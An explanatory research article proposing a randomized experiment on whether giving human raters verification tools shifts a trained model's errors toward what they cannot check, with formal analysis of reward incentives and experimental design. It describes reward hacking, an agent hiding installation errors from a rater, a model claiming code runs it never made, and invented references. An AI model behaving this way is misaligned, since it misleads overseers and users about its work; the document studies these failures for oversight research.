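# Randomizing raters' verification tools to test whether model errors move to what raters cannot check

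## What raters can check, and why the question needs an experiment

Companies pay raters to judge the outputs of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and train the models partly to produce more of what the raters approve. Raters catch some errors and miss others, so a model trained on their judgments could end up making mostly the errors they miss. In a proposed experiment to test this, researchers would randomly give some raters a checking tool, such as a way to run code, and withhold it from the rest. They would then train a separate model on each group's judgments and see whether each model's errors had moved to what its own raters could not check.

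### Training from human feedback

A language model begins by learning to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Human feedback comes afterwards. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out an early and fairly simple version of the method, which they applied to a small model from OpenAI's GPT-2 series. For each prompt they sampled four outputs and asked a rater to pick the best one. (They had tried asking for numerical scores, and found that people struggled to give consistent ones.) They then fitted a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. Fitting means adjusting the network until the raters' actual choices come out as likely as possible under the rule

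$$P(\text{rater picks } y_b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

so that the kind of output raters tend to choose gets a high number.

From then on the reward model stands in for the raters. The policy, which is the usual name for the language model in training, produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of output more probable. Ziegler and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from each score:

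$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from $\rho$. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are still informative. For the summarization tasks, raters supplied 60,000 comparisons while the policy produced two million outputs, so nearly every score came from the reward model, which imitates the raters. The team kept collecting comparisons as the policy changed, because a reward model fitted only to the original model's outputs can misjudge the new ones.

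No step in this procedure measures whether an output is true, and the summarization policies show what can result. They became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source text and skipped the irrelevant opening. Raters preferred the results to summaries written by people, though not to the first three sentences of the article. One explanation the team offered is that some raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Copying is a minor fault in a summary, but the team also gave a more general warning that if the raters who trained a policy also grade it, a high grade shows only that the policy fits those raters, including their quirks.

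### Verification tools

A verification tool lets a rater test an output instead of only reading it. With code execution, a rater can run a sorting function on an empty list and see it crash, even though the code might have looked convincing. With web search, a rater can look up the year a museum opened. With citation lookup, a rater can search a catalogue of publications for the title and authors the model gave, and find the paper, a different paper, or nothing.

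Each tool leaves most of the output unchecked. Running a program, for example, doesn't show whether a reference in the accompanying explanation exists. A tool can also miss errors of the kind it is meant to catch, since a program can pass every test the rater thinks to run and fail others. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of automated checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that 15.3% of a base model's programs for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, passed the original tests but failed a longer set. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong.

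Some projects already let raters use tools. The annotators who judged pairs of outputs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a suite of reward models, could consult a search engine or other companies' language models, under strict guidelines that varied by task type. Their managers prioritized pairs they had classed as objective and uncontroversial. This is sensible, but it means that tool use is tied to checkable tasks, so comparing heavily checked labels with lightly checked ones would also compare different tasks.

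### Errors where raters cannot check

In April 2025 Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behavior, reported that a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, claimed to have run code that it had no means of running. A rater who sees a plausible script and result in such an answer could run the script to check the result, but would need a log of the model's actions to check whether the model had run it. If o3's raters had no such log, they could not have told an invented run from a real one, and both would have earned the same reward.

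Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze a similar case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. An assistant hides the error messages from a failed installation, and the rater, who sees a clean screen, prefers this to a failure with visible errors. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, training on feedback from raters with such partial views produces policies that overstate their performance, spend effort on looking good, or both. They also cite experiments, including those of Wen and colleagues (2024), in which misleading behavior emerged in practice.

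Broader evidence suggests that errors are concentrated where people do not notice them. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. Compared with the early models, the larger ones that developers had tuned to follow instructions, often with human feedback, avoided fewer questions and gave sensible-looking wrong answers much more often, including on difficult questions where the people checking the answers frequently overlooked the errors. The newest of these models date from 2023, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

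None of this shows that the raters' blind spots caused the errors. The most obvious alternative is that what a rater finds hard to check is often hard for a model to get right, so errors would be concentrated there whoever did the rating. In the same study, the models' accuracy fell as the questions got harder for people.

A related alternative explanation is that some facts are obscure to both models and raters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that next-word training makes errors unavoidable on facts that lack repeated support in the training text, such as one-off details, and that tests which score only accuracy then reward guessing. Raters generally cannot confirm one-off details from memory either. The obscurity of the fact would explain both the model's error and the rater's failure to notice it,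 without either causing the other.

The o3 case has another possible explanation. OpenAI (2025) says the released o3 uses Python and web browsing while it reasons. If the model had Python for most of its training but not in a test, it may have said "I ran this" out of a habit formed when the claim was true.

The alternative that is hardest to rule out is that training removed the errors raters caught and left the rest unchanged. Uncheckable errors would then make up most of the remaining errors without having become more common. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, measured this kind of shift in the mix of failures on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where an answer counted as a success only if it was correct and met a format requirement. The share of failures with the proper format rose from 16% before training to 96% after, because the policy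 had mastered the format. Its overall success rate rose from 30% to 65%.

Their figures also show that counting errors per attempt, instead of as a share of all errors, does not fully remove the problem. By subtraction, well-formatted failures rose from about 12 to about 33 per 100 attempts. Much of that rise may not reflect worse arithmetic, since many of the badly formatted answers before training were presumably also wrong but were counted as format failures. Anyone who looked only at the finished model would see errors concentrated in one place and could easily read a motive into that.

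### What randomizing the tools adds

Difficulty and obscurity are properties of the prompt, but checkability also depends on the rater's tools. Experimenters can therefore divide raters into experimental conditions, called arms, and give each arm different tools but the same prompts. Raters in the no-tool arm can only read, but that arm goes through the same training as the others. The arms differ as follows.

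| Raters' tool | Program that gives a wrong result | False statement about a recent event | Reference to a paper that does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | can only read | can only read | can only read |
| Code execution | can test | can only read | can only read |
| Web search | can only read | can test | can often test |
| Citation lookup | can only read | can only read | can test |

Wrong program results may be harder for a model to avoid than false statements about recent events, so comparing across a row proves little. Within a column, the kind of error and the prompts stay the same, and only the raters' tools for checking change.

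Suppose the policy from the no-tool arm gives a wrong program result on 20 of 100 coding prompts, and the policy from the code-execution arm does so on 12 of the same 100. Because the prompts are the same, their difficulty cannot explain the gap. If the gap is also larger than the ordinary variation between training runs, it is the tool's own effect, meaning the change the tool causes in the kind of error it can detect.

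An own effect doesn't show whether the no-tool raters taught their policy to make errors or only failed to remove errors it started with. Two additional measurements help separate these. The first is the starting model's error rate on the same prompts. If that model was already wrong on 20 of the 100, training on the no-tool raters' judgments left the error rate unchanged, but if it was wrong on 15, the training raised it. The second is the rate of errors that the tool cannot detect. If the code-execution policy invents references on 14 prompts in 100 and the no-tool policy does so on 10, the difference is a cross effect. A positive cross effect is migration, meaning that a tool for one kind of error has made another kind more frequent. If training only removes the errors that raters catch, the cross effect should be about zero, so migration would need some further cause, such as raters reading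 references less closely because they are busy running code.

### The experiment in five steps

1. The researchers choose one starting model, a set of prompts, and the kinds of error they will count, with at least one kind that each tool can detect and the others cannot.
2. They assign raters to arms at random: code execution, web search, citation lookup, or no tool. Prompts, instructions and pay are the same in every arm.
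3. Raters judge outputs with whatever their arm allows, and the researchers fit a separate reward model to each arm's judgments. As the policies change, each arm's raters judge fresh outputs from their own policy.
4. The researchers train policies from the same starting model against each arm's reward model. They repeat the whole process several times per arm, because two training runs can end in different places through chance alone.
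5. People who do not know which arm an output came from check the finished policies' outputs with every tool and ample time. This gold audit supplies the error counts, and the researchers compare each tool's arm with the no-tool arm to get the own and cross effects.

Training scores cannot replace the gold audit, because an error that raters accept looks like a success in those scores. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, likewise show that when a program judges the outputs instead of a person, observations made during training are generally not enough to detect the errors the program accepts. They use separate audits of correctness to reduce those errors.

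Searches of the preprint literature have found no study that randomized verification tools across human raters and then trained a separate policy on each group's judgments. The closest comparison of raters with and without help is in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), where a language model wrote criticisms of answers for raters to consider. Raters who saw these criticisms found something to criticize on 78% of inputs, rather than 54%, and gave the model's answers an average rating of 4.9, rather than 5.6, in about the same time. The study measured raters' judgments, the middle of the five steps, but did not train a policy on each set. The help it gave raters was also more text to read, from a model that had learned from the same pool of raters, rather than a way to test the answer.

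The literature on training is much larger, but most of it concerns automated judges. Gupta and Joshi survey 58 studies that measure or mitigate errors in automatically computed rewards, and they include reward models fitted to human preferences only where those models help explain such errors. AI companies already employ raters and train policies on their judgments, so they could have run something like the full experiment without publishing it.

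## How a gap in checking becomes an incentive

Lang and colleagues derive their result about raters with partial views from a mathematical model of how an output looks to the rater. The model shows where the incentive to look good comes from, but it does not determine which of a policy's errors will grow, because that also depends on how often the policy makes each kind of error and which other outputs compete for reward.

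### The return as it looks to the rater

In the model a policy acts, and there is a full record $s$ of what happened. For a chatbot's answer, the record would include whether the program works and whether the cited paper exists. Each record has a true value $G(s)$, which Lang and colleagues call its return. The rater sees only part of the record, the observation $O(s)$, and forms a belief about the rest, which is a probability $B(s' \mid o)$ for every record $s'$ that could lie behind the observation $o$. The return as it looks to the rater is the average over those possibilities:

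$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Suppose a rater values a working program at 1 and a broken one at −1. If the rater sees a tidy program and believes that nine in ten equally tidy programs work, its expected value to the rater is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, whether or not it works.

When the rater compares two outputs, the probability of picking $s_1$ over $s_2$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G_{\text{obs}}(s_1)-G_{\text{obs}}(s_2))}}$$

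where $\beta$ sets how reliably the rater picks the better-looking one. This is the two-option version of the rule Ziegler and colleagues used to fit their reward model. A reward model that learns from enough of these comparisons recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant that makes no difference, because the comparisons carry no information about what the rater couldn't see. Training against it maximizes

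$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\,[G_{\text{obs}}(s)]$$

which is the average apparent return of the policy's outputs. The developers would rather maximize $J(\pi)$, the average of the true return $G$.

Lang and colleagues split the gap for each output into two errors. The overestimation error is $E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s))$, and the underestimation error is $E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$. The broken program above has an overestimation error of 1.8, and a working program that looks just like it has an underestimation error of 0.2. Averaging over a policy's outputs gives $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$.

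### An agent that hides an installation error

Lang and colleagues' installation example shows how the incentive arises. An agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and could now install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can stop after the driver, attempt CUDA with normal logging, or attempt it with an option that discards error messages. A hidden failure subtracts a further $r$ points, because the user would rather know about it.

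The rater reads only the log. If it confirms the driver and has no line about CUDA, either the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or it hid a failure, for a total of $-4-r$. Let $p_H$ be the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure. The silent log then looks worth $1 - p_H(5+r)$, while a failure in plain view looks worth exactly −4. Hiding the error therefore earns more approval whenever

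$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is 5/6, so the rater must be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure before open logging gets the higher rating. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and the rater puts $p_H$ at one half. Open logging is then worth 3.5 points on average, and the rater values it correctly. Discarding the errors is worth only 3.0, but the rater values it at 4.5. Lang and colleagues ran this case with a simulated rater, and the trained model discarded the errors in all ten runs.

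More suspicion does not always help. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the best choice is to stop after the driver and keep the 1 point. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values that honest stop at −4.4. An attempt with full logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it at that. In the simulation, the trained policy made the attempt because a visible failure lost it less approval than an honest stop.

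### What the theorem guarantees

Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, in which a policy has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}$ than a reference policy. The pointless installation attempt is an example of overjustification, in which both the average underestimation error and the true return $J$ are lower than under the reference policy. The rater gets a more accurate picture, but the improvement isn't worth the lost return.

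Their theorem compares the policy that looks best to the rater with the policy that is truly best. If neither is best by the other's standard and observations are deterministic, the best-looking policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the truly best one.

The proof is short. For every output, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, so averaging over a policy's outputs gives

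$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The theorem follows almost directly once one grants that the reward tracks appearances, and the interesting disagreements are about that premise.

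Training selects for policies that look good to raters, and this sometimes misleads raters as a by-product. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the policy that looks best is the best available, even though it looks better than it is. Their result therefore does not show that training rewards deception as such.

### How well the assumptions fit raters with tools

The derivation that the reward model recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ assumes deterministic observations, meaning that the same output always gives the rater the same view. This is reasonable for a rater who only reads, but less so for one who runs a program on a few inputs, because some inputs may reveal a crash that others miss. The derivation then no longer holds exactly, although the incentive to produce outputs that usually pass would presumably remain.

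Real people do not follow this choice rule, called Boltzmann rationality, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. They consider it an optimistic assumption and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also give a small example in which no pattern of choices by the rater leads training to the best action. Two outcomes look identical to the rater, so the reward model has to score them equally unless the rater can see more.

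The proposed experiment depends most on the assumption that the rater's belief stays fixed while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ and the incentive would vanish. A rater who knew that half of a policy's references were invented would discount every reference accordingly, so inventing more would gain the policy nothing on average. Real raters fall somewhere between fixed beliefs and perfect knowledge. Dandekar's (2025) *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions shifted those beliefs.

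The assumption that raters assign probabilities to complete records is also unrealistic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes a belief as a set of estimates, one for each feature the person cares about, such as whether a proof is correct. This fits verification tools rather well, since code execution replaces the rater's estimate of whether a program works with something close to a measurement but leaves the estimate of whether a cited paper exists unchanged.

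### Which error grows

The theorem compares the trained policy with the truly best one, whereas the experiment compares it with the policy from a no-tool arm. The theorem also guarantees inflation or overjustification only in total. Lang and colleagues note that any particular sequence of events may become more or less likely under the best-looking policy.

A made-up case shows how a tool can change which error is rewarded. A user asks which of two sorting methods is faster on nearly sorted lists, and the policy can't answer reliably. A response that says so is worth 0. A guess supported by a benchmark program that gives a wrong result, or by a reference to a paper that does not exist, is worth −1. A well-supported answer would be worth 1. Raters without tools believe that 90% of such benchmarks and 80% of such references are sound, so they value the false benchmark at 0.8 and the false reference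 at 0.6.

| Answer | True return | Apparent return, no tool | Apparent return, code execution | Apparent return, citation lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission of ignorance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benchmark with a wrong result | −1 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Reference to a paper that does not exist | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1 |

In the no-tool arm, the wrong benchmark looks best to raters. When raters can run code, they catch it, and the invented reference looks best instead, although raters judge references exactly as before. Citation lookup doesn't change which answer looks best, because the wrong benchmark already looked better than the invented reference. Errors can therefore move in one direction and not the other. The theorem holds in all three arms, since the best-looking policy in each shows deceptive inflation relative to honest ignorance. The overestimation error falls from 1.8 to 1.6 when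 raters can run code, so they would be slightly less misled overall while invented references went from never to always.

### Exposure

That case assumes training finds the best-looking policy. A real training run starts from a mixture of outputs and reinforces what it happens to sample, so an error that raters would nearly always accept won't spread if the policy almost never makes it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, capture this with exposure, which for a given kind of error is

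$$\text{exposure} = \text{rate at which the policy makes the error} \times \text{false acceptance rate}$$

The expected number of errors of a given kind that earn reward in a training step is the chance that an output contains such an error and earns reward, multiplied by the number of outputs in the step. Lyu and colleagues, who used automated judges instead of raters, found that exposure before training predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first.

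Suppose that in a step of 256 outputs, the size they used, 6% contain a code error and 4% a citation error, or about 15.4 and 10.2 errors. Suppose also that raters accept 70% of errors when they lack the right tool and 20% when they have it. These rates are illustrative, and tools may well catch fewer errors.

| Raters' tool | Accepted code errors per step | Accepted citation errors per step |
|---|---|---|
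| None | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Code execution | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| Citation lookup | 10.8 | 2.0 |

Code execution moves citation errors from second place to first, but the number of accepted citation errors is 7.2 either way. If each accepted error had the same effect on the policy in every arm, citation errors would grow at the same pace with or without code execution, and the cross effect would be zero. Exposure explains why the leading error would differ between arms, but migration also requires each accepted citation error to have a larger effect on the policy when raters can run code.

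### Why closing one gap can strengthen another

Many reinforcement-learning methods reward an output for doing better than the alternatives. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that Lyu and colleagues trained with, compares answers within a group. The policy might generate eight answers to the same prompt, and each gets a reward of 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability.

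Let $q$ be the share of the eight that the judge accepts. The mean reward is $q$, and the squared deviations add up to $8q(1-q)$. Dividing by 7, as is usual for a sample, gives the variance. An accepted answer therefore gets the advantage

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The value of acceptance rises from 0.94 when the judge accepts half the group to 2.47 when it accepts one answer in eight.

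Suppose a group contains three wrong benchmarks, one invented reference and four answers so poor that raters reject them in every arm. Raters without tools accept the benchmarks and the reference, so the accepted share $q$ is 1/2 and each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.94. Raters who can run code reject the benchmarks, so the invented reference is the only accepted answer and its advantage is 2.47. The incentive to invent a reference is 2.6 times as strong, even though raters treat references the same way. Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for only part of this increase. Without that division, the advantage would be $1-q$, which still rises from 0.5 to 0.875.

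Giving raters a tool can also make an error grow that would otherwise have shrunk. As Lyu and colleagues point out, a kind of output becomes more common on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the average output in its group. Suppose that 30% of answers to a prompt are correct, 60% contain a wrong benchmark and 10% contain an invented reference, and that raters accept every correct answer. With the false acceptance rates from before, raters without tools accept 79% of all answers but only 70% of those with invented references, so invented references become less common. Raters who can run code accept 49% of all answers but still accept 70% of those with invented references, so invented references become more common.

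There is some experimental support for this kind of displacement. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), a penalty on the reward hacks that a detector caught led policies to converge on a high rate of hacks it could not catch. (A reward hack is an output that earns reward without doing the intended task.)

All of this requires the two kinds of error to compete for reward on the same prompt. If some prompts call only for programs and others only for references, code execution doesn't change the groups of reference answers, so the advantages of those answers stay the same. Errors on separate prompts can still affect each other through the network's shared parameters, because an update that makes one kind of output more probable usually changes the probability of others too.

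Moya and colleagues derive a condition of this sort for an automated judge that never changes and never rejects a correct answer. They sort outputs into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. Let $v_G$, $v_H$ and $v_N$ be the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make each group more probable, and let $h$ be the share of accepted outputs that are errors. For small training steps, that share grows exactly when

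$$(v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N) + h\,\lVert v_H - v_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative, and it gets larger as errors make up more of what the judge accepts, so an increase in the share of errors can lead to further increases. The first term, called leakage, measures whether a change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct answers. It can be positive or negative. When it is negative enough, the share of errors falls, even though the judge still accepts them. Knowing the raters' blind spots is therefore not enough to predict whether the share will rise or fall.

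### When to expect no migration

Migration should not occur if the policy never produces the other error, because its exposure is then zero, however credulous the raters are. Migration to a very rare error is nearly as unlikely in a short run. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 answers from their starting policy, and only 19 fell into any of the 14 families of trick answer they studied. At that rate, a judge that accepted every trick would reward fewer than 0.03 of them per step. In control runs where the researchers had not planted the tricks beforehand, the policy exploited none within 300 steps. The experiment would therefore have little to detect unless the starting policy regularly invented references, as in the 4% example. A penalty for departing from the starting model, like the one in Ziegler and colleagues' method, would slow the growth further.

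Migration also shouldn't last if the policy can produce correct answers. In the example where 30% of answers were correct, those answers gain faster than invented references once raters can run code, because raters always accept them. As correct answers spread, the average acceptance rate rises past 70% and the share of invented references starts to fall. An audit partway through training could then find migration that a later audit would not. Suppose instead that the policy can't produce correct answers, that raters always reject the 30%, and that each kind of answer grows in proportion to how far its acceptance rate exceeds the average. In the no-tool arm, wrong benchmarks and invented references keep their ratio of six to one as they grow, so invented references end up at about 14% of answers. With code execution, they end up at nearly 100%.

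The incentive therefore depends heavily on prompt difficulty. On easy prompts most of a group is correct, $q$ is high, and an accepted error gains little or loses. Consistent with this, exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs occurred only on prompts that the starting policy seldom solved. An experiment with mostly easy prompts could find no migration, and that result would be weak evidence about hard ones.

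Finally, training depends on the reward model's acceptance rates, and the reward model may generalize from raters' judgments of one kind of error to other kinds. If raters in the code-execution arm keep rejecting confident answers with broken programs, the reward model might learn to give lower scores to confident claims in general, including false citations. If its false acceptance rate for citation errors fell from 0.7 to 0.4, accepted citation errors would drop from 7.2 to 4.1 per step, and the cross effect could turn negative. Generalization could also raise that rate. Once answers with broken programs start losing comparisons, more of the winning answers will rest on references, and a reward model that can't tell real references from invented ones might learn to reward the presence of references.

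## Assigning the tools: arms, units and procedure

Migration is most likely where errors that raters catch and errors that they miss compete for reward on the same hard prompts, so the choice of prompts comes before any decision about raters. Researchers then have to decide which combinations of tools to compare, and how to keep each arm's labels (its raters' recorded judgments) apart through training. For another team to run, the five steps outlined earlier expand into this procedure:

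1. Sample outputs from the starting policy on many candidate prompts and check them with every tool. Keep the prompts that draw more than one kind of error, and set some aside for the gold audit.
2. Plant known errors in a few hundred outputs and have pilot raters look for them, to confirm that each tool exposes only the kind of error it should.
3. Publish a plan that fixes the arms, the number of training runs, the main comparison and the rules for counting errors.
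4. Test the raters' skill without tools, then randomize them to arms within groups of similar skill.
5. Have every arm judge the same outputs from the starting policy. Fit a separate reward model for each training run, and train the policies.
6. Sample new outputs from each trained policy, send them to raters in the same arm, and train again. Repeat for about four rounds.
7. After each round, audit every policy on the prompts set aside.

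### Choosing the prompts and the errors

The closest published procedure uses test programs instead of raters. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 MBPP problems under two rewards. One arm was rewarded for passing each problem's original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105. Both arms used the same problems, random seeds and computing budget. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers to each problem from the starting model, took those that passed the original tests, and recorded the share that failed the larger set. Across 216 problems, that share predicted where training later rewarded such answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean an identical ordering).

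The same kind of audit can estimate exposure before anyone trains a policy on raters' judgments. Auditors with every tool measure how often the starting policy makes each kind of error on each prompt, and pilot raters supply the false acceptance rates. Sixteen answers is a small sample on hard prompts, though. On three problems, Zhang's audit found no wrongly accepted answers among the one to four that passed on each, yet more than half of the answers rewarded during training failed the larger tests.

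Prompts should let a policy support an answer with either a program or a reference, as the earlier question about sorting methods did, so that errors can shift from one kind to the other. The two kinds of error need definitions that don't overlap. A program result is wrong if it differs from what the auditors get when they run the program, and a reference is invented if it matches no published work. Some errors fit neither definition well, such as a program that faithfully implements a misdescription of a real paper. The team can count these separately, but it should make that decision before seeing any results.

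### Which combinations of tools to compare

The smallest design has two arms, one with a tool and one without. Researchers can use it to estimate the tool's own effect and its cross effects. But if invented references become more common when raters can run code, two arms aren't enough to tell whether the cause is that raters could not look the references up. Perhaps raters with code execution favor longer answers, which contain more references of every sort.

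Crossing two tools gives four arms: neither tool, code execution only, citation lookup only, and both. In an earlier example, the policy invented references on 10 of 100 prompts in the no-tool arm and 14 of 100 in the code-execution arm. The table adds made-up rates for the other two arms under two explanations of that rise.

| Raters' tools | Invented references per 100 prompts, if raters' inability to check caused the rise | If code execution adds them regardless |
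|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Code execution | 14 | 14 |
| Citation lookup | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 8 |

The arm with both tools is the only one that distinguishes the explanations. The relevant quantity is the interaction, which is the effect of code execution when raters can't look up citations minus its effect when they can:

$$(Y_{\text{code}} - Y_{\text{none}}) - (Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{lookup}})$$

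Here $Y$ is the error rate in each arm. The interaction is 4 under the first explanation and 0 under the second. It combines four averages instead of two, so its standard error is about 1.4 times that of the cross effect. It also depends on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios, so researchers should compare both. If longer answers raised invented references by 40% in every arm, the both-tools arm would be 5.6 and the interaction 2.4, even though raters' blind spots had no effect.

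The experiment needs a no-tool arm, even though dropping it would save a quarter of the runs, because the contrast between code execution only and citation lookup only can't show whether errors have moved. Suppose that each tool halves its own kind of error and does nothing else, so that the no-tool policy makes 20 code errors and 10 citation errors per 100 prompts, the code-execution policy 10 and 10, and the citation-lookup policy 20 and 5. Each tool arm then has more of the errors its raters couldn't check than the other tool arm does, although neither kind of error is more common than it was without tools.

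Crossed designs usually save runs because every run contributes to the estimate of every tool's effect, but that saving is less useful here. In the first explanation's column, code execution adds 4 invented references without lookup and 0 with it, so averaging over all four arms gives an effect of 2, half the migration without lookup.

Adding web search as a third tool makes eight arms if the team crosses all three. A half-fraction is a standard way to cut this to four, with each tool in two arms and each pair of tools together in one. The four arms are either the three single-tool arms and the arm with all three tools, or the no-tool arm and the three two-tool arms. Neither set contains both the no-tool arm and a single-tool arm, so neither gives an own effect or a cross effect directly. Researchers would have to compare the two arms that have a tool with the two that lack it, which works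 only if the tools don't interact.

Search and citation lookup interact, since both can expose an invented reference. For example, code execution might have no effect on references, while the policy invents them on 10 prompts in 100 when raters have neither search nor lookup, 6 with search, 4 with lookup, and 4 with both. In the half-fraction with the single-tool arms, the two arms with code execution would average 7 and the two without it 5, so code execution would appear to add 2, which could be mistaken for migration. In the other half-fraction, it would appear to remove 2.

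Crossing two tools is the better first experiment, and code execution and citation lookup are the best pair because they overlap least. A team that also wants search could run five arms: no tool, each tool alone, and all three together. This design would estimate every own and cross effect. But if a cross effect disappears in the arm with all three tools, researchers won't know which of the added tools removed it.

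### Keeping the tools' domains apart

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews automated judges that gather evidence before giving a verdict. Across 34 judges with tools, it counts 60 pairings of a judge with a type of tool, most often code execution or search. One evaluation can use several tools in sequence. Overlap between tools is harmless, or even useful, when the aim is an accurate verdict, but in this experiment it blurs the difference between own effects and cross effects, so each tool needs limits.

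| Tool | Errors it should expose | What else it could reveal | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Crashes, wrong outputs, false claims about a program's results | Web pages, if the program can go online | No network connection |
| Web search | False statements about recent events | Cited works, programming documentation, sites that run code | A fixed archive of news articles |
| Citation lookup | References to works that don't exist | Facts about the subject, from abstracts | Titles, authors, dates and journals only |

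A news archive will sometimes mention a scientific paper, so researchers need to test the restrictions in a pilot. Raters with each tool judge outputs that contain one planted error, and researchers compare their catch rates with those of pilot raters who have no tool. Each tool should raise the catch rate for its own kind of error and leave the other rates about unchanged. If search still helps raters catch invented references, the team can count those errors as part of search's own effect and use only program errors to measure its cross effect.

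Tools should also be available on every prompt. You and colleagues describe judges that follow fixed rules and send a case to search, code execution or another tool according to its type. A rating interface built that way would offer the code runner only on coding prompts, so tool access would again depend on the task. The tool should be added to the same screen that raters without tools see. Zhang's larger test set replaced the original tests instead of extending them, and on 313 of 378 problems the two sets had no test in common. The arms in that experiment therefore differed in which errors each reward could miss, as well as how many.

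These measures control what the tools offer but not whether raters use them. A rater in the no-tool arm can still search the web on a phone.

### What to randomize

Randomly assigning raters balances their skill and diligence across arms, on average, but the experiment measures the errors of the trained policies. The assignment therefore has to be maintained at every level between a rater and a policy.

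| Level | Assignment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The same prompts in every arm, in random order | Difficulty can't differ between arms |
| Rater | One arm for the whole experiment | Raters don't carry habits from one arm to another |
| Batch of labels | One training run | Chance differences in who judged what vary between runs |
| Reward model | One batch, with a fresh random starting point | A quirk of one reward model affects one run only |
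| Training run | Its own reward model and random seed | The run counts as one observation |

Zhang treats the random seed as the unit of inference, which makes sense when the reward is a fixed set of tests. When the reward comes from raters, repeating only the policy training would understate the variation. If a team trained five policies against one reward model that happened to score answers with many references highly, all five would be affected by that preference. Their agreement would be little evidence of what another group of raters with the same tool would produce.

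If all the raters' labels train one reward model, randomizing their tools can't show how the tools change the model's errors, because there would be no policies trained on labels from different tool groups to compare. The experiment could still show how the tools change raters' judgments.

Pooling also discards much of the information gained from the tools. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects raters' judgments but is missing from the reward model's input. It proves that, with unlimited random comparisons, a standard reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer each output to the alternatives. The three answers in the earlier example were an admission of ignorance, a benchmark with a wrong result, and an invented reference. If raters always pick the better-looking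 of two answers, the arms rank them as follows.

| Raters' tool | Best-looking | Middle | Worst-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong benchmark | Invented reference | Admission |
| Code execution | Invented reference | Admission | Wrong benchmark |
| Citation lookup | Wrong benchmark | Admission | Invented reference |

When the three groups supply equal numbers of labels, the wrong benchmark wins two thirds of its comparisons, the invented reference wins half, and the honest admission wins one third. The pooled reward model therefore ranks them in the same order as raters with no tools do, with the wrong benchmark first, even though a third of the raters caught it every time.

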